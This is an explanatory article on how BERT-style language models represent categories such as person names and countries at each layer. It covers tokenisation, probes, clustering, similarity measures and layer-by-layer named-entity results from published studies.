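# How BERT-style language models encode person names, countries and other word categories, layer by layer

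## What are BERT's word vectors, and what counts as a category?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It takes in a passage and produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. Other programs can use these vectors to classify the passage, answer questions about it or find the names in it. Words that people use in similar ways tend to receive similar vectors, so researchers have asked whether categories such as person names and countries form recognisable groups among them. The answer depends partly on the layer, because BERT processes text in successive steps, called layers, and computes a new vector for each word at every layer. Most of the detailed work on this question dates from 2019 to 2022, but BERT is still commonly used in language research in 2026.

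### One sentence, layer by layer

In the sentence "Jordan signed the treaty", "Jordan" may be a country or a person, and the other three words don't make it entirely clear which.

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, so a program called a tokeniser first converts the sentence into those entries. According to Google's documentation for the released code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the tokeniser normalises the text, separates punctuation from words, and then breaks any word missing from the vocabulary into fragments called subword pieces. The four words of the example are common enough to have their own entries, but rarer names often don't. The surname Johanson, for instance, becomes "johan" plus "son", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. The tokeniser also adds a marker at each end of the sequence, so the example has six tokens in all.

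Each token then receives its first vector. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced, every vector has 768 numbers. The model looks up three vectors and adds them together:

input vector = token vector + position vector + segment vector

The token vector depends only on the vocabulary entry, the position vector on the token's place in the sequence, and the segment vector on whether the token belongs to the first or second of two passages. The sum of these three vectors, after rescaling, is the word's vector at layer 0, also called the embedding layer. At this point, the vector for "Jordan" is not yet affected by "signed" or "treaty". The different senses of a word therefore share a single entry. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, give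 the example of "suit", whose closest entries in BERT's table of token vectors include both "lawsuit" and "slacks".

Twelve layers follow, identical in design but with different learned weights. Each begins with an attention step, which moves information between words. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix the values:

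weight of j for i = softmax over j of (query of i · key of j / √64)

update for i = sum over j of (weight of j for i × value of j)

The 64 is the length of each query and key. BERT-base runs twelve of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and joins their outputs to get 768 numbers again. If "treaty" has a large weight for "Jordan" in one head, some of the content of the "treaty" vector passes into the "Jordan" vector. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. After each of these two steps, the layer adds the output to the vector that went into the step, so it revises a word's vector instead of replacing it.

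The sentence yields thirteen vectors for each of its six tokens, counting layer 0, or 78 in total. Suppose that BERT also processes "Jordan missed the free throw". The name comes first in both sentences, so its two vectors at layer 0 are identical. They differ from layer 1 onwards because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, which are different. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018), published when Google released the model, explained that older methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave "bank" the same vector whether the text concerned a bank account or the bank of a river. BERT's attention also runs in both directions at every layer. This helps with a name at the start of a sentence, because a model restricted to the preceding words would have no context for it.

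(Published layer numbers need some care. Many papers number the layers after the embedding layer from 1 to 12, whereas Zhao and colleagues appear to number the same layers from 0 to 11.)

### Training on hidden words

Nobody gave BERT a list of countries. Its main training task was to recover missing words from some 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. For each passage, the training program selected 15% of the tokens at random. It replaced 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The model then used the last layer's vector at each selected position to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the quantity −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the original token. (A second task, judging whether one passage really followed another, ran alongside.)

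If the word "Jordan" is hidden in "Jordan signed the treaty", plausible candidates for the gap include Egypt, France, the surnames of presidents and the word "he". Countries fit many of the same gaps, and a model that gives them similar vectors can use what it has learned about one to predict another. This is a natural explanation for why categories appear in the vectors, although Devlin and colleagues did not set out to test it. It also suggests that the categories need not match a dictionary's, because the task rewards similarity of use, and the names of countries and presidents are used similarly in sentences about signing treaties.

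The mask symbol never appears in ordinary text, so a model trained only on masked positions would face unfamiliar input when used. To reduce this mismatch, Devlin and colleagues left 10% of the tokens selected for prediction unchanged and replaced some others with random tokens.

### From many vectors to one

BERT produces a vector for each occurrence of a word, but a researcher who wants to compare a hundred names with a hundred countries usually needs one vector per word. There are two common ways to get one, and their results can be quite different.

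Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation*, used both contextual and context-free word vectors. For the contextual vectors, they ran Yelp review sentences containing each word through the model and averaged the word's vectors at each layer, so "Germany" had one average per layer. For the context-free vectors, they gave the model the word alone between the start and end markers. They call the result a context-0 vector; other papers use the term "decontextualized". A context-0 vector still changes from layer to layer, since the word can attend to itself and to the two markers, but no surrounding sentence affects it.

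Words of several pieces need a further step. The usual recipe is to average the pieces within each occurrence and then to average the occurrences:

vector of a word at layer L = mean over sentences of (mean over the word's pieces at layer L)

In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) compared this recipe with several alternatives, such as taking the largest value at each position in the vectors or keeping only the last piece's vector. They tested each method against human judgements of how similar or related two words are, using 4,917 word pairs. Averaging at both stages worked best, and it beat the context-0 method by a wide margin. They note that the context-0 method gives the model a lone word, an unnatural input that probably never appeared in its training.

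More sentences also gave better averages. On one of the four sets of word pairs, the rank correlation between BERT-base and the human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.70 as the total number of sentences increased from 10,000 to 100,000 (roughly from 5 to 50 per word). The best-performing layer also tended to move upwards as the number of sentences grew; on a set of verb pairs, it moved from layer 1 to layer 4. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the greater variation of vectors in later layers, which takes more sentences to average out. The layer at which a property appears clearest may therefore depend partly on how many sentences went into each average.

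An average also discards a lot of information. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in every layer of BERT, a single fixed vector could explain, on average, no more than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. The average may still preserve the word's category, since that may be exactly what the occurrences have in common. Zhao and colleagues tested six kinds of one-vector-per-word representation for information about categories, and averages from one of BERT's upper layers did best.

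Context-0 vectors carry a different risk. Sevastjanova and colleagues examined a version of BERT with an adapter meant to remove gender bias. An adapter is a small trainable module added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In the context-0 vectors, the adapter seemed to have introduced a new bias, because all sorts of words, even countries, had moved closer to female pronouns than to male ones. The contextual vectors had lost the gender information, as intended. The researchers concluded that the apparent bias was an artefact of presenting words alone.

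The method of combining subword pieces seems to be a smaller concern for English names. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine methods in nine languages with two multilingual models, one of them a version of BERT. The BERT model's tokeniser split only 14.3% of English words, compared with 67.3% of Finnish words, and the choice of method mattered less for finding names than for grammatical tasks. But rare names are the most likely to be split, so a category's average can hide problems with its rarer members.

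### Capital letters

Google released BERT in cased and uncased versions. The uncased tokeniser converts everything to lower case and strips accents, so Turkey and turkey, or China and china, become the same token, and the model can tell them apart only from the rest of the sentence. The cased version keeps the distinction. *Smaller BERT Models* generally recommends the uncased model, except for tasks where capitals are informative, such as recognising names.

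More recent evidence complicates that advice. Paik and von der Wense (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes*, compared the two versions on hospital notes, where capitalisation is erratic. Before any extra training on medical text, the uncased model scored higher on two of three tasks that involve marking phrases in the notes. They also tested how far the cased model depended on capitals by converting the test text to lower case. Its score fell by 19 and 14 percentage points on two tasks of finding details that could identify a patient, but by only 4 points on a task of finding medical concepts. This fits the idea that much of the benefit of capitals is in recognising names, at least in a cased model. Among studies of BERT's categories, Sevastjanova and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used the uncased model, while others used the cased one. Names could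 group together in a cased model partly just because they are capitalised.

### Named-entity recognition and its labels

The task of marking the names in a text and assigning each a type is called named-entity recognition, or NER. Its best-known English dataset comes from a 2003 competition, which Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, describe. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled Reuters news stories from 1996 by hand, with four types of name:

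| Label | Covers | Names in the English training set |
|---|---|---|
| LOC | locations | 7,140 |
| PER | persons | 6,600 |
| ORG | organisations | 6,321 |
| MISC | other names, including adjectives such as "Italian" | 3,438 |

Every word has a tag. "O" means the word is outside any name, and "I-PER" means it is inside a person's name. In the original files, a "B-" tag, for beginning, appears only where two names of the same type are adjacent. Many later versions put it on the first word of every name. In "Jordan signed the treaty", the last three words are tagged O, and "Jordan" is tagged as a location or a person, depending on which the writer meant.

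There is no label for countries. The 2003 paper's example marks Baghdad as a location, and Tjong Kim Sang's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, which describes an earlier competition with the same four types, gives Argentina the same label. Training on these labels pushes a model to separate Argentina from a footballer, but not from a city. Some mentions of countries also don't count as locations. Where one name contains another, the annotators usually labelled only the larger one, so "Japan" within "Bank of Japan" would fall under organisations.

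Devlin and colleagues adapted BERT to this task by adding a small classifier on top of the cased model. They fed the classifier the last layer's vector for the first piece of each word and continued training all the weights on the labelled data. BERT-base reached an F1 score of 92.4 on the test set, compared with 88.8 for the best entry in the 2003 competition. F1 combines the share of proposed names that are correct with the share of true names found, and a name counts only if its boundaries and type both match.

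### Three ways to define a category

The simplest way to define a category is to list its words. Sevastjanova and colleagues took lists from research on social bias, most of them about a hundred words long, including male and female person names and countries with high and low GDP. Lists are easy to build and can be used with either kind of vector. But a list puts a word in the same category wherever it occurs. "Jordan" and "Chad" are both countries and common first names, so if "Chad" is on the country list, it counts as a country even in a restaurant review about somebody called Chad. The choice of lists also limits which divisions can be found. Lists split by gender can show whether names separate by gender, but not whether they separate by nationality or profession.

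Labels on individual occurrences avoid the first difficulty. Zhao and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus with 34 classes, in which "Apple" is an organisation in some sentences and a food in others, and "Airheads" is sometimes a sweet and sometimes a film. They trained a classifier for each class on the vectors (a method called probing) and counted a word as correct in a class if the classifier was right on at least half of the word's occurrences in that class. Unlike a word list, these labels let researchers test whether the sentence changes how the model represents a word. However, the findings can be no finer than the labels. An experiment with the CoNLL-2003 types may show that locations can be identified very accurately from BERT's vectors, without showing whether the vectors distinguish countries from other locations.

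The remaining approach starts from the vectors. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) objected that categories chosen in advance reflect researchers' expectations and miss anything else the model has learned. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and grouped their vectors at each layer into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined a sample of 279 clusters from the last layer and found 243 of them meaningful. Here, a cluster counts as a category if people can recognise what its members share, whether that is a topic, a grammatical form or a suffix. A cluster can have several labels, such as "country names" and "begins with a capital".

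Clustering can find groups that nobody thought to look for, but it too can miss categories. The researchers chose the number of clusters, and with 1,000 of them, a broad category such as person names will probably be split across many small groups. Dalvi and colleagues also dropped words that occurred more than ten times, to keep the computation manageable. In a sample from 250,000 news sentences, that rule would presumably exclude the best-known countries. Not finding a single "country" cluster would therefore be weak evidence that BERT does not distinguish countries, since a classifier trained on the same vectors might still identify them easily.

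## How can a category be measured at each layer?

Researchers measure categories in several ways because the methods can give different results for the same layer. Some researchers compare the positions of the vectors directly, and others train a classifier and test how well it identifies the category. A classifier may be able to pick out the countries in a layer even if their vectors are not close together.

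### Similarity and nearest neighbours

The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To compare a word with a whole category, Sevastjanova and colleagues averaged its similarity to every word on the category's list.

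A cosine value means little by itself. The vectors in a layer tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so 0.6 may be high in one layer and ordinary in another. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared layers in eight recent language models, and subtracted the layer's average vector from each word's vector before calculating cosines. Another option is to ignore the values and ask only which words are closest. Neighbour purity does this for a single layer:

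purity of w = (number of w's k nearest neighbours that share its category) / k

Neighbour overlap compares two layers, or two models:

overlap of w = (number of words among w's k nearest neighbours in both) / k

Schiekiera and colleagues call this second quantity NN@k. Researchers usually average both measures over all the words.

Suppose each vector in a model has two numbers and a length of 1, so an angle describes the vector completely. The table shows three person names and three countries at an early and a late layer, with k = 2. "Jordan" is on the country list.

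| Word | Early angle | Nearest two, early | Late angle | Nearest two, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 10° | France, Ahmed | 10° | Ahmed, Peter |
| Ahmed | 40° | Kenya, France | 15° | Maria, Peter |
| Peter | 70° | Jordan, Kenya | 22° | Ahmed, Maria |
| France | 14° | Maria, Ahmed | 80° | Kenya, Jordan |
| Kenya | 46° | Ahmed, Peter | 86° | France, Jordan |
| Jordan | 75° | Peter, Kenya | 35° | Peter, Ahmed |

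At the early layer, every name has a country right beside it. Only Maria and Jordan have a neighbour from their own category, one each, so the mean purity is (0.5 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.17. At the late layer, five of the words have a purity of 1, and the mean rises to 0.83. Jordan's purity is 0 because it is now among the people. The mean doesn't show this, so checking individual words is useful, especially ambiguous ones.

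Between the two layers, Maria keeps Ahmed as a neighbour and Jordan keeps Peter, while the other four words keep none of their neighbours. The mean overlap is therefore also 0.17. An overlap this low means that the neighbourhoods have changed a lot, but not that they have become better sorted. If Maria's neighbours had changed from Ahmed and Peter to Anna and John, its overlap would be 0 even though its purity would be 1 at both layers.

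Both measures need to be compared with chance. If a category contains m of the n words, random placement gives an expected purity of (m − 1) / (n − 1), which is 0.4 here, so the early layer's purity is below chance. With a hundred names and a hundred countries, chance is almost 0.5, so a purity of 0.5 would not be evidence of grouping. Expected overlap is k / (n − 1), which is 0.4 for the six words but only 0.002 for ten neighbours among 5,000 words. The choice of words also affects the results. If a researcher added African cities to the example, Kenya's nearest neighbours might become Nairobi and Lagos, and its purity would fall even though no vector had changed.

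### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a word's category from its vector, while the language model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear. For a vector h, it calculates

probabilities = softmax(A h + b)

where A and b are learned numbers that give each category a score, which softmax converts into a probability. With two categories, this amounts to dividing the space with a flat boundary. A probe with one hidden layer can bend the boundary:

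probabilities = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ h))

W₁ and W₂ are again learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researcher trains a separate probe at each layer and compares the probes' scores on test examples.

At the late layer of the six-word example, a straight line at 28° separates the three people from the three countries, so a linear probe could classify every word correctly, including Jordan, whose neighbours are both people. At the early layer, people and countries alternate, and no straight line can classify more than four of the six words correctly. A probe with enough hidden units could still fit all six by curving its boundary between them, but it would succeed only because it is so flexible, since the early layer doesn't group the words in any useful way.

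### What a high probe score may really reflect

In a typical experiment on sentences, "France" appears many times in the training data and again in the test data. A probe can then do well by recognising the word "France" and recalling its label, without finding anything that countries have in common. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each word a random label, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. In a control task for names, "Maria" might always count as a country and "France" as a person. The language model had no reason to learn such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then calculated

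selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The experiments tested how well probes could identify parts of speech from ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

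The same problem can distort comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. If so, a small drop in probe accuracy towards the top of a model may mean that the word's identity has become harder to read, while the category is as easy to read as before.

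Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a control task. Similarly, "Jordan" would have one label whether it meant a person or a country. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that any success on random labels must come from the probe alone. I think this general concern is right, because vectors that clearly identify a word make any labelling of words easier to learn.

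Researchers still use the technique. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports selectivity for modern language models, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) includes a control with random labels for each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them, so a complicated, memorising probe scores worse.

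A more direct remedy is to test the probe on words that were absent from its training data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) defines the memorisation effect as accuracy on seen words minus accuracy on unseen words. When each word has a single averaged vector, an ordinary split into training and test words mostly keeps the test words unseen, but variants of a training word can still end up in the test set. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a probe of word categories for which "dog" and "Dog" could fall on opposite sides of the split. It also describes a repeat of the test that kept all forms of a word on the same side.

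### Measuring what a layer adds

Even for unseen words, the layer 0 vector may already reveal a lot about the category, since most country names rarely refer to anything else. One way to measure what a later layer adds is to subtract the score of a probe on layer 0 from the score of a probe on the later layer. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this can miss new information in the later layer if that layer has also lost information. Suppose a probe labels 90% of names correctly from layer 0, 88% from layer 9, and 96% from both vectors together. Layer 9 supplies information that layer 0 lacks, perhaps about whether a particular "Jordan" is a person, but it has lost some that layer 0 had, so subtraction gives −2 points.

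Their solution is to give the probe the layer 0 vector in both cases:

conditional score = score(layer 0 vector joined to later vector) − score(layer 0 vector joined to zeros)

In the example, this gives +6 points. Hewitt and colleagues measured the scores in bits, using the probability that each probe assigned to the correct label. They applied the method to RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT. Before this correction, information about parts of speech seemed to decline in the later layers, but the only part that declined was information already available at layer 0. The correction did not change the trend across layers for named entities. This is reassuring for the study of names, although the result comes from one dataset and linear probes.

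Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from some simple part of the input, such as a name's spelling, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the whole input. When the target is a number T and the simple input is O,

floor = 1 − (average variance of T once O is known) / (total variance of T)

The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and calculates

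share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories, a probe can be scored by accuracy instead of the share of variance explained. If spelling alone identified 80% of countries, a probe with 90% accuracy would achieve half of the possible improvement over spelling, assuming a maximum of 100%.

Garg tested this on an earlier finding that the Llama-2 language models represent where places are. As a baseline, the letter sequences in place names alone explained 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world. The published probes closed 63–77% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. Within New York City, however, the spelling baseline scored 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one. Those probe scores could have come from borough names and numbers in the text. Country names have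 similar clues, such as the endings in "Finland" and "Uzbekistan", so it would be sensible to add a spelling baseline to studies of BERT.

The result depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses, and a floor that is too low makes the model look better than it is. Garg also set the ceiling to 1 for most published language-model probes because there was no way to estimate it. Conditional probing needs no ceiling, but its baseline is the model's own layer 0, whereas Garg's can be anything in the input.

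Choosing the wrong baseline can make a probe's results seriously misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy at one layer, far above chance in a significance test. But differences in how the problems were formatted entirely explained the result. Capital letters pose a similar risk in cased BERT, though less so when a probe distinguishes people from countries.

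### Matching clusters to labels

Clustering needs no labels until the end. Dalvi and colleagues' approach, which Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, automated, starts with every word occurrence in its own cluster. The algorithm, known as Ward's method, repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the spread within clusters:

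cost of merging A and B = (size of A × size of B) / (size of A + size of B) × (distance between their averages)²

It stops at a number of clusters, K, that the researcher has chosen. A cluster then matches a label if

(members of the cluster with the label) / (members of the cluster) ≥ θ

Dalvi and colleagues set the threshold θ at 90%. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, raised it to 95% and counted only clusters with more than five different words. (The formula printed by Sajjad and colleagues divides by the number of words with the label. But a single cluster could hardly contain 90% of all nouns, so this is presumably a slip.)

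With K = 2, the late layer of the six-word example has one cluster of France and Kenya and another of Maria, Ahmed, Peter and Jordan. The second is 75% people, so it doesn't count as a people cluster at a 90% threshold. With K = 3, Jordan has its own cluster, leaving a cluster that contains only people. Sajjad and colleagues and Durrani and colleagues tried standard methods for choosing K, but the results were unreliable. They settled on 1,000 and 600 clusters, respectively, and found similar patterns at other values of K.

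Match rates for different labels are also hard to compare, because broad labels are easier to match. A cluster of assorted nouns matches "noun" but not "country". When Dalvi and colleagues merged their part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. Mistakes in the labels also affect match rates, and Sajjad and colleagues produced many of their labels automatically with BERT-based classifiers.

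The silhouette score measures how well separated groups are without a threshold. For each word,

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the word's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the six-word example, the average rises from −0.29 at the early layer to 0.51 at the late one, while Jordan's own score at the late layer is −0.59.

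### Two-dimensional maps

Many studies present their vectors as a scatter plot, which means reducing 768 numbers to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions in which the vectors vary most, and plots each word's position along them. The share of variation that the plot retains is

(variance along direction 1 + variance along direction 2) / (total variance in all directions)

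If this share is low, words that look close may be far apart in the directions left out. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that researchers often use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to this.

For each word i, t-SNE turns distances in the original space into a set of weights that sum to one:

weight of j for i = exp(−distance² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of the same quantity over all other words)

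A setting called perplexity determines the scale σᵢ, and so roughly how many neighbours count. t-SNE averages the two weights for each pair and rescales the result to get a value p. It then calculates a corresponding value q from the plot, proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²), and moves the points to minimise the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs. UMAP is also designed to keep neighbours together, but it works from a network of links between them.

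Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to 0 as one likes. Adding the same amount to every squared distance changes the top and bottom of the fraction above by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. One can therefore make all the distances nearly equal and still get the same plot. This change preserves the order of each point's neighbours, so such a plot may correctly show which points are closest to each other but greatly exaggerate how separate the groups are. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, which could hide an unusual name.

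According to *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025), for many datasets no method of mapping the data to a fixed, small number of dimensions can keep neighbours close and everything else distant. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots can change from run to run. They can also stay the same while reflecting only noise, so getting the same clusters again doesn't prove they are real.

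Some of the most direct evidence about names and countries in BERT depends on two-dimensional projections. Sevastjanova and colleagues compared models by how much each word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped, because projected plots can come out rotated or flipped. But they found those neighbours in the two-dimensional plot, not among the original vectors, so some of the changes they observed could come from the projection. Their software also displays cosine similarities calculated from the full vectors, which offers a partial check.

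### Readable but not close together

A category can be perfectly readable by a probe and have no influence on who a word's nearest neighbours are. Suppose that each vector has one number for region and another for category:

| Word | Region | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre | 5 | 1 |
| France | 5 | −1 |
| Kamau | −5 | 1 |
| Kenya | −5 | −1 |

A linear probe can classify all four words using only the sign of the second number. But Pierre is 2 units from France and 10 from Kamau, so the nearest neighbour of Pierre is a country. Kamau's nearest neighbour is also a country, and each country's nearest neighbour is a person. With k = 1, purity is therefore 0, while probe accuracy is 100%. The category accounts for 1/26 of the variance, or about 4%, and a plot of the direction with the most variance would show only region.

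*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy and one hard. It answered both perfectly on new data. But in the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, and a PCA plot grouped the inputs by the easy answer alone. A category can therefore be important even if it explains little of the variance. A high probe score also does not show that a model uses a category. Testing that requires changing the vectors and observing the effect.

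Another reason clustering methods can miss a readable category is that some of them need a gap between groups, while a probe needs only a boundary. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares linear probes of image-recognition networks with a clustering method that detects groups only where sparsely filled regions separate them. The clustering revealed structure in the later layers that was hard to see from probe accuracy, which had levelled off. So two layers with the same probe score can arrange a category quite differently.

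The distance between two groups can also grow while a probe becomes less accurate at telling them apart. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the average vectors of idiomatic and ordinary sentences. In one of their two models, Gemma-3-1B, this distance grew through most of the layers even as probe accuracy declined. The finding is tentative because they used only 40 sentences. It could happen if the vectors in each group spread out faster than the group averages move apart, which would make the groups overlap more.

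## At which layer can a word's category be read, and does the model use it?

Probes can identify many names from BERT's layer 0 vectors, before attention has combined any words. In experiments from 2019 and 2020, their scores rose steeply over the first few layers, then more slowly to a peak or plateau in the upper half of the model. To test whether BERT uses information about entity labels, researchers removed it from the vectors, and the model got worse at predicting words.

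### Named-entity scores at each layer

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer of the cased BERT models. They used the CoNLL-2003 labels for people, locations, organisations and other names, and the probe had to choose each word's tag from that word's vector alone. They also trained probes for parts of speech and for coreference, which here meant deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing. These are the results for BERT-base, in percent (F1 for names, accuracy for the other two):

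| Layer | Names | Change from previous layer | Parts of speech | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.50 | – | 89.99 | 74.93 |
| 1 | 66.94 | +13.44 | 93.80 | 75.35 |
| 2 | 71.08 | +4.14 | 95.76 | 75.19 |
| 3 | 73.83 | +2.75 | 96.08 | 75.83 |
| 4 | 77.28 | +3.45 | 96.57 | 76.14 |
| 5 | 78.81 | +1.53 | 96.68 | 76.35 |
| 6 | 80.81 | +2.00 | 96.95 | 75.95 |
| 7 | 81.50 | +0.69 | 96.92 | 75.37 |
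| 8 | 82.45 | +0.95 | 96.80 | 76.39 |
| 9 | 82.71 | +0.26 | 96.68 | 76.62 |
| 10 | 82.66 | −0.05 | 96.54 | 76.84 |
| 11 | 82.42 | −0.24 | 96.40 | 76.88 |
| 12 | 80.64 | −1.78 | 96.09 | 76.78 |

At layer 0, BERT's vectors were about as useful for finding names as GloVe's, which scored 53.22. Layer 1 accounted for 46% of the improvement between layer 0 and the peak, and the first four layers together accounted for 81%. The score barely changed from layer 8 to layer 11.

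The jump at layer 1 makes sense because this is the first layer at which a word's vector can reflect its neighbours. A probe on layer 0 cannot detect that "Bank" begins a longer name in "Bank of Japan". Part of the jump may also come from adding the rest of the word, without any interpretation of the sentence. According to Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues represented each word by its last subword piece, so the layer 0 vector for "Johanson" would have been the vector for "son".

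BERT-large, which has 24 layers, showed a similar pattern. Its score rose from 53.95 to 65.92 at layer 1, peaked at 84.44 at layer 17, and then dropped to 74.83 at layer 24, lower than at layer 7. Judged only by its last layer, BERT-large would seem to represent names worse than BERT-base does, although its best layer is better.

Liu and colleagues suggested that layers close to the output specialise in the training task and lose some general information. They could test this only on versions of ELMo, since the code for training BERT wasn't available. In those models, the layers that were better at predicting words tended to do worse on the probing tasks.

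Even the best of these scores is far below the 92.4 that BERT-base reached when Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it. Liu and colleagues took the gap as a sign that such models capture little transferable information about entities. Their own follow-up on ELMo points to a different explanation. When they gave the probe a hidden layer of 1,024 units, its score for names rose from 82.85 to 87.19, and a probe that could also combine information from neighbouring words did about equally well. It seems that much of the missing information was already in each word's vector, in a form that a flat boundary couldn't pick out. (A larger probe can also memorise more, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed, so some of the improvement may not reflect the vectors.)

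### Thirty-four classes of word

Four types of name make for a coarse test. Zhao and colleagues' 34 classes also include languages, foods and currencies.

The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no classifier, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, for each class at each layer of the uncased BERT-base. The test set had 77,706 word-class pairs, such as "Roberta" as a person. Running BERT on every occurrence would have taken too much time and energy ("France" as a location occurs 98,582 times in the corpus), so they sampled at most 100 occurrences of each pair. Each pair had equal weight and counted as correct if the classifier was right on at least half of its sampled occurrences.

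The score rose layer by layer to almost 85% F1, though the last two layers added very little. The largest gain, about 4 points, was between the first and second layers after the embeddings, which Zhao and colleagues call layers 0 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, averaging older word vectors called fastText over the whole sentence. This beat BERT's first two layers, but BERT did better from the third layer on. By the last layer, BERT was 16 points ahead of a similar average of its own token vectors. Attention therefore does much more for these classes than collect nearby words, but its advantage takes a few layers to appear.

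The published scores pool all 34 classes, so they don't show whether persons and locations follow the same trend across layers. These two classes make up 46% of the test combinations (19,212 for persons and 16,859 for locations), so a trend absent from both would be unlikely to dominate the overall score. But the two classes could easily differ from each other without the pooled score showing it.

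These scores may have leveled off in the top layers, while Liu and colleagues' scores for names fell, because Zhao and colleagues' classifiers had a hidden layer, which can pick up information that a linear probe misses. Their rule of counting a combination as correct at 50% could also hide a small decline. The choice of test words may matter less. The CoNLL-2003 test set repeats many names from the training set, so a classifier can succeed by recalling a familiar word's label, but Zhao and colleagues' training and test words appear to be different. If a word's identity becomes harder to read in the last layers, as Hewitt and Liang suggested for ELMo, that would lower the CoNLL scores but not Zhao and colleagues'. However, when Hewitt and colleagues corrected for information available at layer 0, the trend for named entities in RoBERTa stayed the same, which counts against this explanation.

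### First readable, most readable and largest gain

"The layer that encodes names" can mean at least three things, and Liu and colleagues' scores give a different answer for each.

The layer where names are first readable depends on the standard. If the probe only has to find a useful share of names, they are readable at layer 0. With a threshold of 80, they are first readable at layer 6 in BERT-base and layer 10 in BERT-large. Readability increases most at layer 1 in both models and peaks at layer 9 in BERT-base and layer 17 in BERT-large.

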